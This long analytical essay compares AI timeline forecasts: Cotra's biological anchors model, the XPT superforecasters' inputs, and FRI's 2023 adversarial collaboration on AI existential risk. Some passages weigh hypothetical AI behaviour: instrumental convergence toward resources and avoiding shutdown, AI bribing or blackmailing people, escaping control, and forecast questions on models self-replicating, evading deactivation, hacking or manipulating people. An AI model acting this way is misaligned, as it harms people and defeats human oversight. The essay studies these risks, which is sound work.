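Cotra first estimates how much computation transformative AI would require, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. She assumes the training methods of 2020 and takes her reference points from biology: the computing power of a human brain, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, the information in the genome, and all the computation that animals' brains performed over the course of evolution. The evolutionary total is about 10^45 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra spreads her probability across this range.

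The other half of the model is a forecast of what developers can afford in year *t*:

effective computation(*t*) = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

The efficiency term accounts for better algorithms, which let a developer achieve the same result with fewer operations. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by year *t* is then the probability Cotra assigned to it requiring less than that year's effective computation. Cotra expected this method to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when other obstacles might remain, and to understate it late in the century, when researchers might have found a different route.

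This table sets Cotra's inputs beside the superforecasters' medians that Hadshar substituted for them. The last column has later estimates, mostly from Epoch.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) | 4.2 × 10^18 (2023) |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | about 3 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $50 million (GPT-4, 2022) |
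| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 1.1–2.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 0.4–0.6 |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 falls from Cotra's estimate of about 46% to about 20%. Hadshar gets 32% using the optimistic ends of the superforecasters' ranges and 7% using the pessimistic ends. The probability of a date after 2100 rises from about 22% to 40%.

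Hadshar puts the resulting median at about 2080 in one post and about 2090 in another. A straight line between the model's outputs for 2070 (35%) and 2100 (60%) crosses 50% in 2088, which supports the later figure. Both posts compare this with 2040, the overall median Cotra reached in 2022 after revising her model, but the 46% comes from her original inputs. With those inputs, a straight line between the model's outputs crosses 50% in about 2056, and Cotra gave 2050 as her own median at the time. Replacing the inputs therefore delays the median by 30 to 40 years, about ten years less than the comparison with 2040 suggests.

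The biggest cause of the difference was how much forecasters expected spending to grow. Many XPT forecasters multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Cotra asked how much a company would spend if it thought it could build transformative AI, and considered its cash, its ability to borrow, and the cost of projects such as the Apollo programme. Her estimate was about $100 billion for a single training run by 2040, while the superforecasters' medians imply less than $200 million.

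Forecasters may have predicted low spending because they expected AI late, rather than the other way round. In the comments on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023), one reader argues that forecasters who thought transformative AI needed less computation would also have predicted more spending, since companies would have more to gain. According to another comment, Cotra's estimate of the computation required matters more than any other input, and a different but reasonable choice would bring the median to about 2030. The XPT had no question about this requirement, so the model can't show how the superforecasters reached their dates.

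In Epoch's model, such inputs can affect the median and the late tail very differently. With Epoch's own inputs, the median arrival date for transformative AI is 2036, but the model still gives a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Hadshar finds that superforecasters' inputs delay the median by 29 years. They raise the chance of no arrival this century only to 34%.

### How the inputs have fared

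The superforecasters' figure for the price of computation was out of date when they gave it. One XPT team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an old Wikipedia article and so predicted future prices higher than those already available. Cotra's figure was much closer, though the two figures differ partly because the XPT asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

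The superforecasters' median forecast for spending in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022. The forecasters could not have known this because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, but they did know that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. For 2030, their median was $100 million and their 95th percentile was only $250 million.

According to the full XPT report, the experts initially forecast much faster growth in spending but lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Experts of all kinds ended up forecasting growth of roughly 6% to 20% a year, and superforecasters 6% to 11%. Epoch's projection from past trends was 34% to 91%. On this question, talking to superforecasters seems to have made the experts less accurate.

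In Anthropic's recent disclosures, however, Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

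Multiplying the superforecasters' spending by their FLOP per dollar gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest run in 2024, and their growth rates raise that to about 4 × 10^25 in 2026. The same calculation with Cotra's inputs gives about 6.6 × 10^27 for 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models are much closer to the superforecasters' figure. Cotra's forecast would be the better one (on a logarithmic scale) if the largest run anywhere in 2026 exceeded about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is possible, since companies usually keep these numbers secret.

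The superforecasters may have been less wrong about the size of training runs than their spending forecasts suggest. This does little to support their late dates, because AI became far more capable anyway. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

Both sides badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. The superforecasters' figure implies that algorithmic efficiency improves about 1.5-fold each year, which is faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch's data, puts the actual rate at about threefold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold rate, based on the growth in capability that extra computation can't explain. From 2024 to 2030, efficiency would improve about 13-fold at the superforecasters' rate (using the unrounded figure), about 730-fold at the threefold rate, and nearly 47,000-fold at the sixfold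 rate. Even the sixfold rate may be too low if Epoch's data overstate the computation behind recent Claude models.

The superforecasters could have been right about ImageNet, a standard collection of images, and still have supplied the wrong number for a model of transformative AI. The XPT asked about efficiency in classifying those images, and Hadshar extended the answer to AI in general. Cotra also based her estimate largely on this kind of data. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can vary tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and a hard one.

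The error greatly affects the forecast dates. Astral Codex Ten describes a recalculation by John Crox, who put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's update of Cotra's model. Effective computation had grown 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had expected, and the corrected model put AGI in 2030. The superforecasters' inputs imply that effective computation only doubles each year from 2024. The corrected model's median of 2030 is 17 years earlier than the superforecasters' median in FRI's 2026 survey, so they evidently don't accept the model as a full account of what AGI requires. One reason may be the delay between building capable AI and seeing its effects across the economy.

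Whether efficiency can keep improving this fast depends partly on what is causing the improvement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI.

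Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that researchers need computers to test their ideas, and that a company will buy more computers when its researchers become more productive. In one of Tadepalli's models, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. Quadrupling research computing while labour stays the same would then make progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If Tadepalli is right, the XPT teams' argument about spending also applies to algorithms, because their efficiency will improve more slowly when budgets stop growing, unless AI labour grows fast enough to compensate.

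## What did eight weeks of direct argument in 2023 reveal?

Karger and colleagues reported that four months of discussion changed few minds in the XPT, even though FRI rewarded participants for persuasive arguments. A post on Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants may never have properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that a few months of debate alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough. FRI tested that possibility in April and May 2023 with an eight-week adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in detail.

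Each group had 11 members. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

FRI first asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On each call, the pair summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 cruxes. Participants spent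 about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
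|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001%–2% | 2.4%–55% |

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited a development outside the debate: governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so the group's mean fell while its median rose.

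Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate either. At the end, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and both groups described their opponents' case fairly. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement of the study pointed out one omission. The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that humanity survives only if many things go right.

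Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the participating scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars could run studies together to test their theories, which was harder for the 2023 participants because they were arguing about the year 2100.

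### Capable AI and a transformed world

The two groups agreed closely about whether very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about what would follow.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but isn't widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
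| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" is AI that beats humans at cognitive work in over 95% of economically relevant domains. For the last question, participants gave the year in which they expected AI's power over people to match or exceed the power people had over other species in 2023. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

On growth, the groups didn't even overlap. The highest skeptic gave 11.2% and the lowest concerned participant gave 15%.

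A planner who hears that superforecasters have "late timelines" therefore needs to know which event they were forecasting. The skeptics' forecasts gave little reason to assume that machines would still be worse than people at most cognitive work in 2100, but much more reason to doubt that machines at least as good as people would quickly transform the economy or take control of it.

Forecasters who agree about 2100 can still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Two people can both give it a 90% chance by 2100 when one has a median date of 2035 and the other 2065. Rosenberg and colleagues give no median date for powerful AI, so we can't tell from their figures whether the XPT's 14-year gap on advanced AI had narrowed by 2023. The figures also come from only 22 people, whom FRI had picked because they disagreed about risk.

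The year 2450 also deserves little weight. It is the median answer of 11 people forecasting more than four centuries ahead, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over such a period. Many participants made the same point about their own long-run forecasts.

### Why the skeptics expected a long delay

The skeptics thought the last few percent of tasks could take a very long time to automate. They cited self-driving cars, where most driving proved easier to automate than the remaining difficult cases. AI that could do 95% of cognitive work might still depend on people for some of the most important parts.

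How much the remaining human tasks would slow economic growth depends on how quickly people can rearrange their work. Suppose workers divide their time evenly between 100 equally necessary tasks, and AI takes over 95 of them. If everyone moved to the other five, each of those would get 20 times as much labour, and output could rise 20-fold. That is growth of about 16% a year if the change takes 20 years, or about 3% if it takes a century. Real workers can't switch jobs so freely, but the example suggests that a few leftover human tasks rule out explosive growth only if adoption is also slow.

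The skeptics expected slow adoption. Blake (FRI gave every participant an alias) argued that people stay attached to old technology longer than forecasters expect. Ash added that inventions made by AI would also take time to spread. The concerned group replied that AI with human-level abilities would speed up AI research, because it would work faster and more cheaply than human researchers. This is a good reason to expect faster research, but it doesn't make a hospital or a ministry change its procedures any sooner. Some of the concerned group accepted the point. Quentin called the delay in integrating AI into the economy the most interesting and helpful argument the skeptics had made.

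The skeptics also saw robotics as an obstacle. They cited Moravec's paradox, that machines often struggle with physical skills people find easy. They thought AI would need those skills to gain power over physical resources, and some doubted that the necessary advances would come by 2100. Quentin replied that AI could act through computer systems, or could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. This is a reasonable argument that AI could do harm without robots, but it is weaker on economic growth, since people or machines would still have to build the factories.

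The skeptics expected limited gains from training AI on ever more text. In follow-up interviews, two of them said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people do. Gus thought AI still needed new concepts, including a better grasp of cause and effect. Ume, from the concerned group, agreed that adding computing power to existing models wouldn't be enough, but thought researchers could succeed by cleverly combining existing methods.

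Finally, people might decide not to use powerful AI, or might find it too expensive. The skeptics' median probability for this outcome was 20.4%, about five times the concerned group's. Subtracting that from the 90% they gave to powerful AI existing at all leaves roughly 70% for powerful AI that people deploy widely by 2100, though this is approximate because the medians may come from different people. Decisions not to deploy therefore can't explain most of the wait until 2450.

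A better explanation is that many skeptics didn't expect AI to take charge even after it was everywhere. They thought it might remain a tool like the internet, act on its own but stay under the control of people or other AI systems, or gradually merge with humanity. If AI did nearly all the work but people kept making the decisions, AI would never count as having displaced them. The 405-year gap is therefore partly a disagreement about control, and it exaggerates how much the groups disagreed about the pace of technology. The growth forecasts of 2% and 43% are a better guide to their disagreement about economic change.

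Participants disagreed on whether fast economic growth would be a bad sign. When FRI asked how a year of 15% growth by 2070 would affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, ten raised them, eight lowered them, and four left them unchanged. Some reasoned that such growth would require very powerful AI, which would be dangerous. Others reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control the AI behind it.

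### Why one group feared catastrophe and the other didn't

FRI asked separately about three ways AI might lead to extinction by 2100:

| Route to extinction by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

The groups were furthest apart on what AI would do on its own. Skeptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, that few would require wiping out humanity, and that an indifferent AI might ignore us. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to kill every cockroach on Earth.

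The concerned group relied on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. On this view, an AI that needs resources people are using, or treats people as an obstacle, is dangerous even if it isn't hostile to them. The cockroach comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because humans have driven many other species to extinction without trying.

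Skeptics accepted that instrumental convergence was possible but wanted evidence that it happens. They also argued that deception and violence have drawbacks, so an AI might achieve more by other means, and that an AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values. Stella, from the concerned group, replied that a system can imitate human behaviour across its training data without copying the thought processes behind it, and might then act quite differently in a new situation.

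The groups also disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Skeptics stressed that people live in many remote places and that some would survive almost anything. To test how much this mattered, FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1%, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32%. The ratio between the groups was therefore 32, compared with around 200 for existential catastrophe. This suggests that the possibility of survivors explains part of the disagreement, but much of it is about whether AI would cause mass death at all.

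The groups also disagreed about how society would respond. Skeptics expected early harms to provoke regulation and better safeguards. The concerned group expected companies and governments to keep racing because advanced AI would be so valuable. One member of this group complained that laboratories were already neglecting simple precautions.

The political response to AI may have mattered more than the participants' own forecasts suggest. FRI asked them to estimate the risk if the United States adopted at least four of the 12 policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had suggested. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if that happened and about 23% if it didn't, a small difference. Yet during the eight weeks, three concerned participants lowered their overall estimates because of the political response, which had barely begun.

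Some of the gap was about when harm would come. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in people's satisfaction with their lives. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave 35% and the skeptics 7.6%. For 2100 to 2200 the order reversed, with 3% for the concerned group and 12% for the skeptics, and for the eight centuries after that the figures were 1% and 20%. Over the whole thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. (The skeptics' three figures add up to more than 30% because medians needn't sum.)

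Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods. That is true of the totals, but a skeptic's 20% over eight centuries may reflect little more than ignorance. The figures for this century are more useful. A government concerned about any severe damage from AI by 2100, not only extinction, would find that the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about five.

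### Trust in long arguments

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics thought this of the claim that humanity would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it of the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

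Both groups used arguments with several steps, so Rosenberg and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the concerned group was more willing to trust such theoretical arguments. The skeptics reasoned that extinction requires AI to become superintelligent, acquire dangerous goals, escape control and then succeed in killing everyone, and they multiplied the chances of each step. Five such steps with a 50% chance each give about a 3% chance of extinction. The concerned group listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of those, with an 80% chance each, the chance of survival is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%.

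Teshi, a concerned participant, called these two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". The arithmetic is sound in both, but the answer depends on which outcome a forecaster treats as normal, so the omission from the skeptics' summary matters. The skeptics understood their opponents' individual arguments about AI, but may not have realized that those opponents started from the opposite default.

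In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader suggests that the concerned group had to use long arguments because nothing like advanced AI has ever existed. A skeptic can point to history, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another reader accepts this but thinks it doesn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records.

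The concerned group's failure to persuade the skeptics is some evidence against its argument, but the skeptics had earned their forecasting records on questions about the next year or two, where history is a much better guide. The skeptics also failed to persuade the concerned group. We would learn more by checking whether people who trust long arguments forecast less accurately on other subjects, which FRI named as a question for future research.

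### How to measure a crux

FRI hoped to find questions that would settle part of the argument by 2030, and it scored each candidate in two ways. One of the scores, "value of information", measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7%. Even so, she expects to learn only about 2% as much from this question as she would from an infallible prediction of whether the catastrophe will happen.

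"Value of discrimination" measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The best question on this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It ranked highest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

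Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, were the median pair on this question:

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The score is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no question on which two people give probabilities *p* and *q*, it simplifies to:

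disagreement = (*p* − *q*) × log₁₀(odds of *p* / odds of *q*)

The odds of *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). FRI used this score because a difference in percentage points gives a move from 0.1% to 1.1% no more weight than one from 20% to 21%.

The next step is to decide how likely a "yes" is. Blake said 15% and Yael 31.5%, and FRI combined the two by taking the geometric mean of their odds:

√(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, which is a probability of 22.17%

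The expected score is then 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% below the current score using FRI's unrounded figures. Reducing the 22.7-point gap by 5.35% gives the 21.48 points that Rosenberg and colleagues report. Averaging the gaps in points gives about 21.7. Either way, the best question in the study should narrow the gap between a typical pair by about one percentage point.

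A "yes" would move Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by much more than Blake's. They converge on average only because a "no" is more likely and would lower Yael's estimate a little.

The calculation also depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely a "yes" is. If both had said 22%, and each had forecast consistently, their expected disagreement could not have shrunk. Each person's possible future estimates must average out to their current one, so neither can expect to move towards the other. The convergence arises because averaging Blake's 15% with Yael's 31.5% gives "no", the reassuring answer, more weight than Yael does. A good convergent crux is therefore a near-term event that the two sides think is likely to different degrees.

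The skeptics' low estimates also limited how much any single crux could be expected to change their minds. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Several cruxes together might still have a larger effect than any one, but FRI didn't ask how participants would react to combinations.

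### What would count as a "yes" by 2030?

These are the median answers on six of the questions. Each pair of risk figures gives the estimate if the event happens by 2030, followed by the estimate if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | Risk: skeptics | Risk: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.75% |
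| METR or a similar group finds the replication abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.78% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 17.78% |
| AI needs 100 times less computation within one month | 2% | 15% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 32% / 23.06% |
| XPT superforecasters' median extinction risk reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.67% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.39% |

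The mathematics question covers the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved Hilbert problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The answer is "yes" only if an AI has produced the key pieces of a solution to at least one of them in response to prompts, so a mathematician could still guide the work.

The skeptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. By their own forecasts, a "yes" would barely change either group's estimate of the risk, and the concerned group's would fall slightly. Solving such a problem would answer doubts about AI's reasoning, but the skeptics' main doubts were about its goals, its physical abilities and how quickly society would hand over control.

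These were ten-minute forecasts, however, and people may react differently when the event actually happens. FRI asked one question twice, about AI causing two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour, which was below their starting estimate. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

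The efficiency question requires a 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency in a single month. Estimates of algorithmic progress from Epoch AI and Astral Codex Ten are far lower, ranging from threefold to sixfold a year, or roughly 10% to 16% a month. A sudden breakthrough could still produce the required gain before 2030.

The power-seeking question depends on what both the AI and its developer do. The AI must have cost at least $10 million to develop and must do something on FRI's list, such as hacking, taking control of a bank account or manipulating people on its own initiative. Its developer must then try to disable or destroy it. If an AI hacked into another company's computers during a test, merely ending the test probably wouldn't count as trying to disable it.

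A "yes" on the replication question requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things, including avoiding deactivation, so a successful break-in is not enough. Avoiding deactivation could mean anything from restarting a spare copy to hiding inside a secure data centre. A "no" would be informative only if the tests were hard enough to detect these abilities, and evaluators are struggling to keep up with the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even its expanded set of tasks for testing AI on long pieces of work is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of them.

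## Could the gap come from who took part or how they were scored?

The AI experts' date of 2046 for advanced AI is the median of only nine answers. Nine other experts might have given a different date after hearing the same arguments, and so might a different group of superforecasters.

### How much could luck explain?

On the Bostrom question, the five AI experts' median answer for 2050 was 46%. Suppose the five answers were 20%, 30%, 46%, 70% and 90% (only the 46% is real). If the person who said 90% had said 10%, the median would fall to 30%, about ten points above the superforecasters' 20.5%. If the person who said 20% had said 80%, it would rise to 70%.

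Changing one of five answers can move the median no further than the next answer above or below it. How far the median could move therefore depends on how spread out the answers are, and the AI experts' spread on this question tripled during the tournament.

Luck could also have produced some of the 14-year gap on advanced AI. Suppose AI experts in general had the same median as superforecasters, 2060, and a third of them would have said 2046 or earlier. A random sample of nine AI experts would still have a median of 2046 or earlier about 14% of the time. Experts of all kinds also had a median of 2046, and under the same assumptions a random sample of 23 of them would have a median that early about 5% of the time. If only a quarter would have said 2046 or earlier, the chances drop to about 5% for the sample of nine and 0.5% for the sample of 23.

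These calculations assume that experts answered independently, and at least one didn't. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a biology expert admitted going along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions. The other specialists' answers may therefore add less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

Luck could explain much of the gap in dates, but it explains the gap in risk poorly, because 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that the 95% confidence intervals around medians like these are fairly narrow. The top of the interval is about three times the bottom for experts and twice the bottom for superforecasters, so the two intervals are unlikely to overlap.

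### Were the experts unusually worried about AI?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a leading threat to humanity. According to the full XPT report, about 42% of the experts (roughly 34 people) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (roughly eight). The report also found that 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of superforecasters. These figures cover experts in every field, so the shares among the 32 AI specialists could be higher or lower.

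Recruitment probably contributed to the gap. One call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. FRI accepts that the people who signed up were not a representative sample of experts in their fields.

A commenter on FRI's announcement suspects that the experts who took part were also unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will soon kill everyone. Superforecasters already spend their spare time on forecasting contests, but it is more unusual for an expert to agree to argue with strangers for months about the end of the world. The commenter cites the experts' high drop-out rate as a sign that many had second thoughts about taking part. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested the participants' personalities.

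If ties to effective altruism had made the XPT experts' dates unusually early, we would expect ordinary AI researchers to have given later ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the largest survey of published AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 2,778 respondents. But AI Impacts ran that survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its 2022 survey, which asked nearly identical questions, is a fairer comparison with the XPT.

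In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2059. In FRI's post-tournament survey, the XPT's AI experts gave only a 20% chance by 2070 of a similar milestone, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. So the wider field seems to have expected such AI sooner than the XPT's experts did, the opposite of what the selection theory predicts. The comparison is rough, because only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and small changes in wording can move these answers by decades.

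Samotsvety (2022), the small forecasting group, provides another check. In September 2022 it published the combined forecasts of 11 members, and separately those of the five who apparently hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining:

| Forecast | All 11 | The five |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |

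If the combined figures are simple averages, the other six averaged about 37%, 70% and 50%. The six expected AGI somewhat sooner than the five did and were about twice as worried about it.

Suppose that held for the XPT too, and involvement in effective altruism roughly doubled a person's estimate of the risk. With 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters involved, the experts' average would be about 1.3 times the superforecasters'. Even if every AI expert were involved, their average would be only about 1.8 times the superforecasters', but their actual median for extinction was about eight times as high. This comparison is rough because the numbers of people are small and the XPT figures are medians. It suggests that recruitment from effective altruism explains a modest part of the gap in risk estimates and very little of the gap in dates.

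Selection matters much more for the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and from the wider effective altruism community. FRI also chose the skeptics for their low estimates, so we can't use the gap between the two groups to estimate how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

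### What did the superforecasters know about AI?

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, describes the tournament in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he claims to have known as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had one clear success, with someone who thought it a mystery how AI could ever understand cause and effect. After he recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that person began to think the problem might be solvable.

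McCluskey also thought the debate covered too many questions. The tournament had 59, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

Other participants left similar complaints in the comments on Astral Codex Ten's post. One believed that FRI had counted them as a superforecaster although they weren't one, and recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. One of their teammates believed that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. But another participant made the opposite complaint to McCluskey's, saying that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their views.

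Knowing little doesn't obviously lead people to predict late dates. But if both sides knew little, they may have fallen back on different defaults, which could have contributed to the gap. A superforecaster might assume the future will resemble the past, while a specialist in existential risk might adopt the view common among colleagues.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doesn't think the participants were incompetent, because they gave sensible answers to questions with a historical record. Past plagues suggest roughly a 20% chance of a comparable natural one by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, which he considers reasonable given modern medicine. Still, the two groups differed by a factor of two on a question with centuries of data. FRI found that participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war,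 so some of the gap in AI risk estimates may come from a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is.

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and wondered whether he had to defer to the tournament. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% but no further, mainly because McCluskey's account made the skeptics' arguments sound poor. Alexander relied heavily on one person's experience, since McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

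FRI's main reply to these complaints is the 2023 study, in which participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on AI risk alone. Rosenberg and colleagues call the result "moderate evidence against" the idea that the disagreement persists because of low-quality participants, low engagement or misunderstanding. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that critics can always demand more engagement, and that he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

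The 2023 study shows that some superforecasters can learn the arguments well and remain unconvinced. But FRI had picked its nine superforecasters for their skepticism, so they were probably among the hardest to persuade. A typical superforecaster from the XPT might have changed their forecast more after the same reading. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most of them didn't want to change their answers.

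### Strong forecasters who expected AGI early

In January 2023, eight forecasters from Samotsvety gave much earlier dates than the XPT's superforecasters, although they too had strong forecasting records:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety: AGI | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| XPT superforecasters: advanced AI | under 5% | about 32% | about 80% |
| XPT superforecasters: Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

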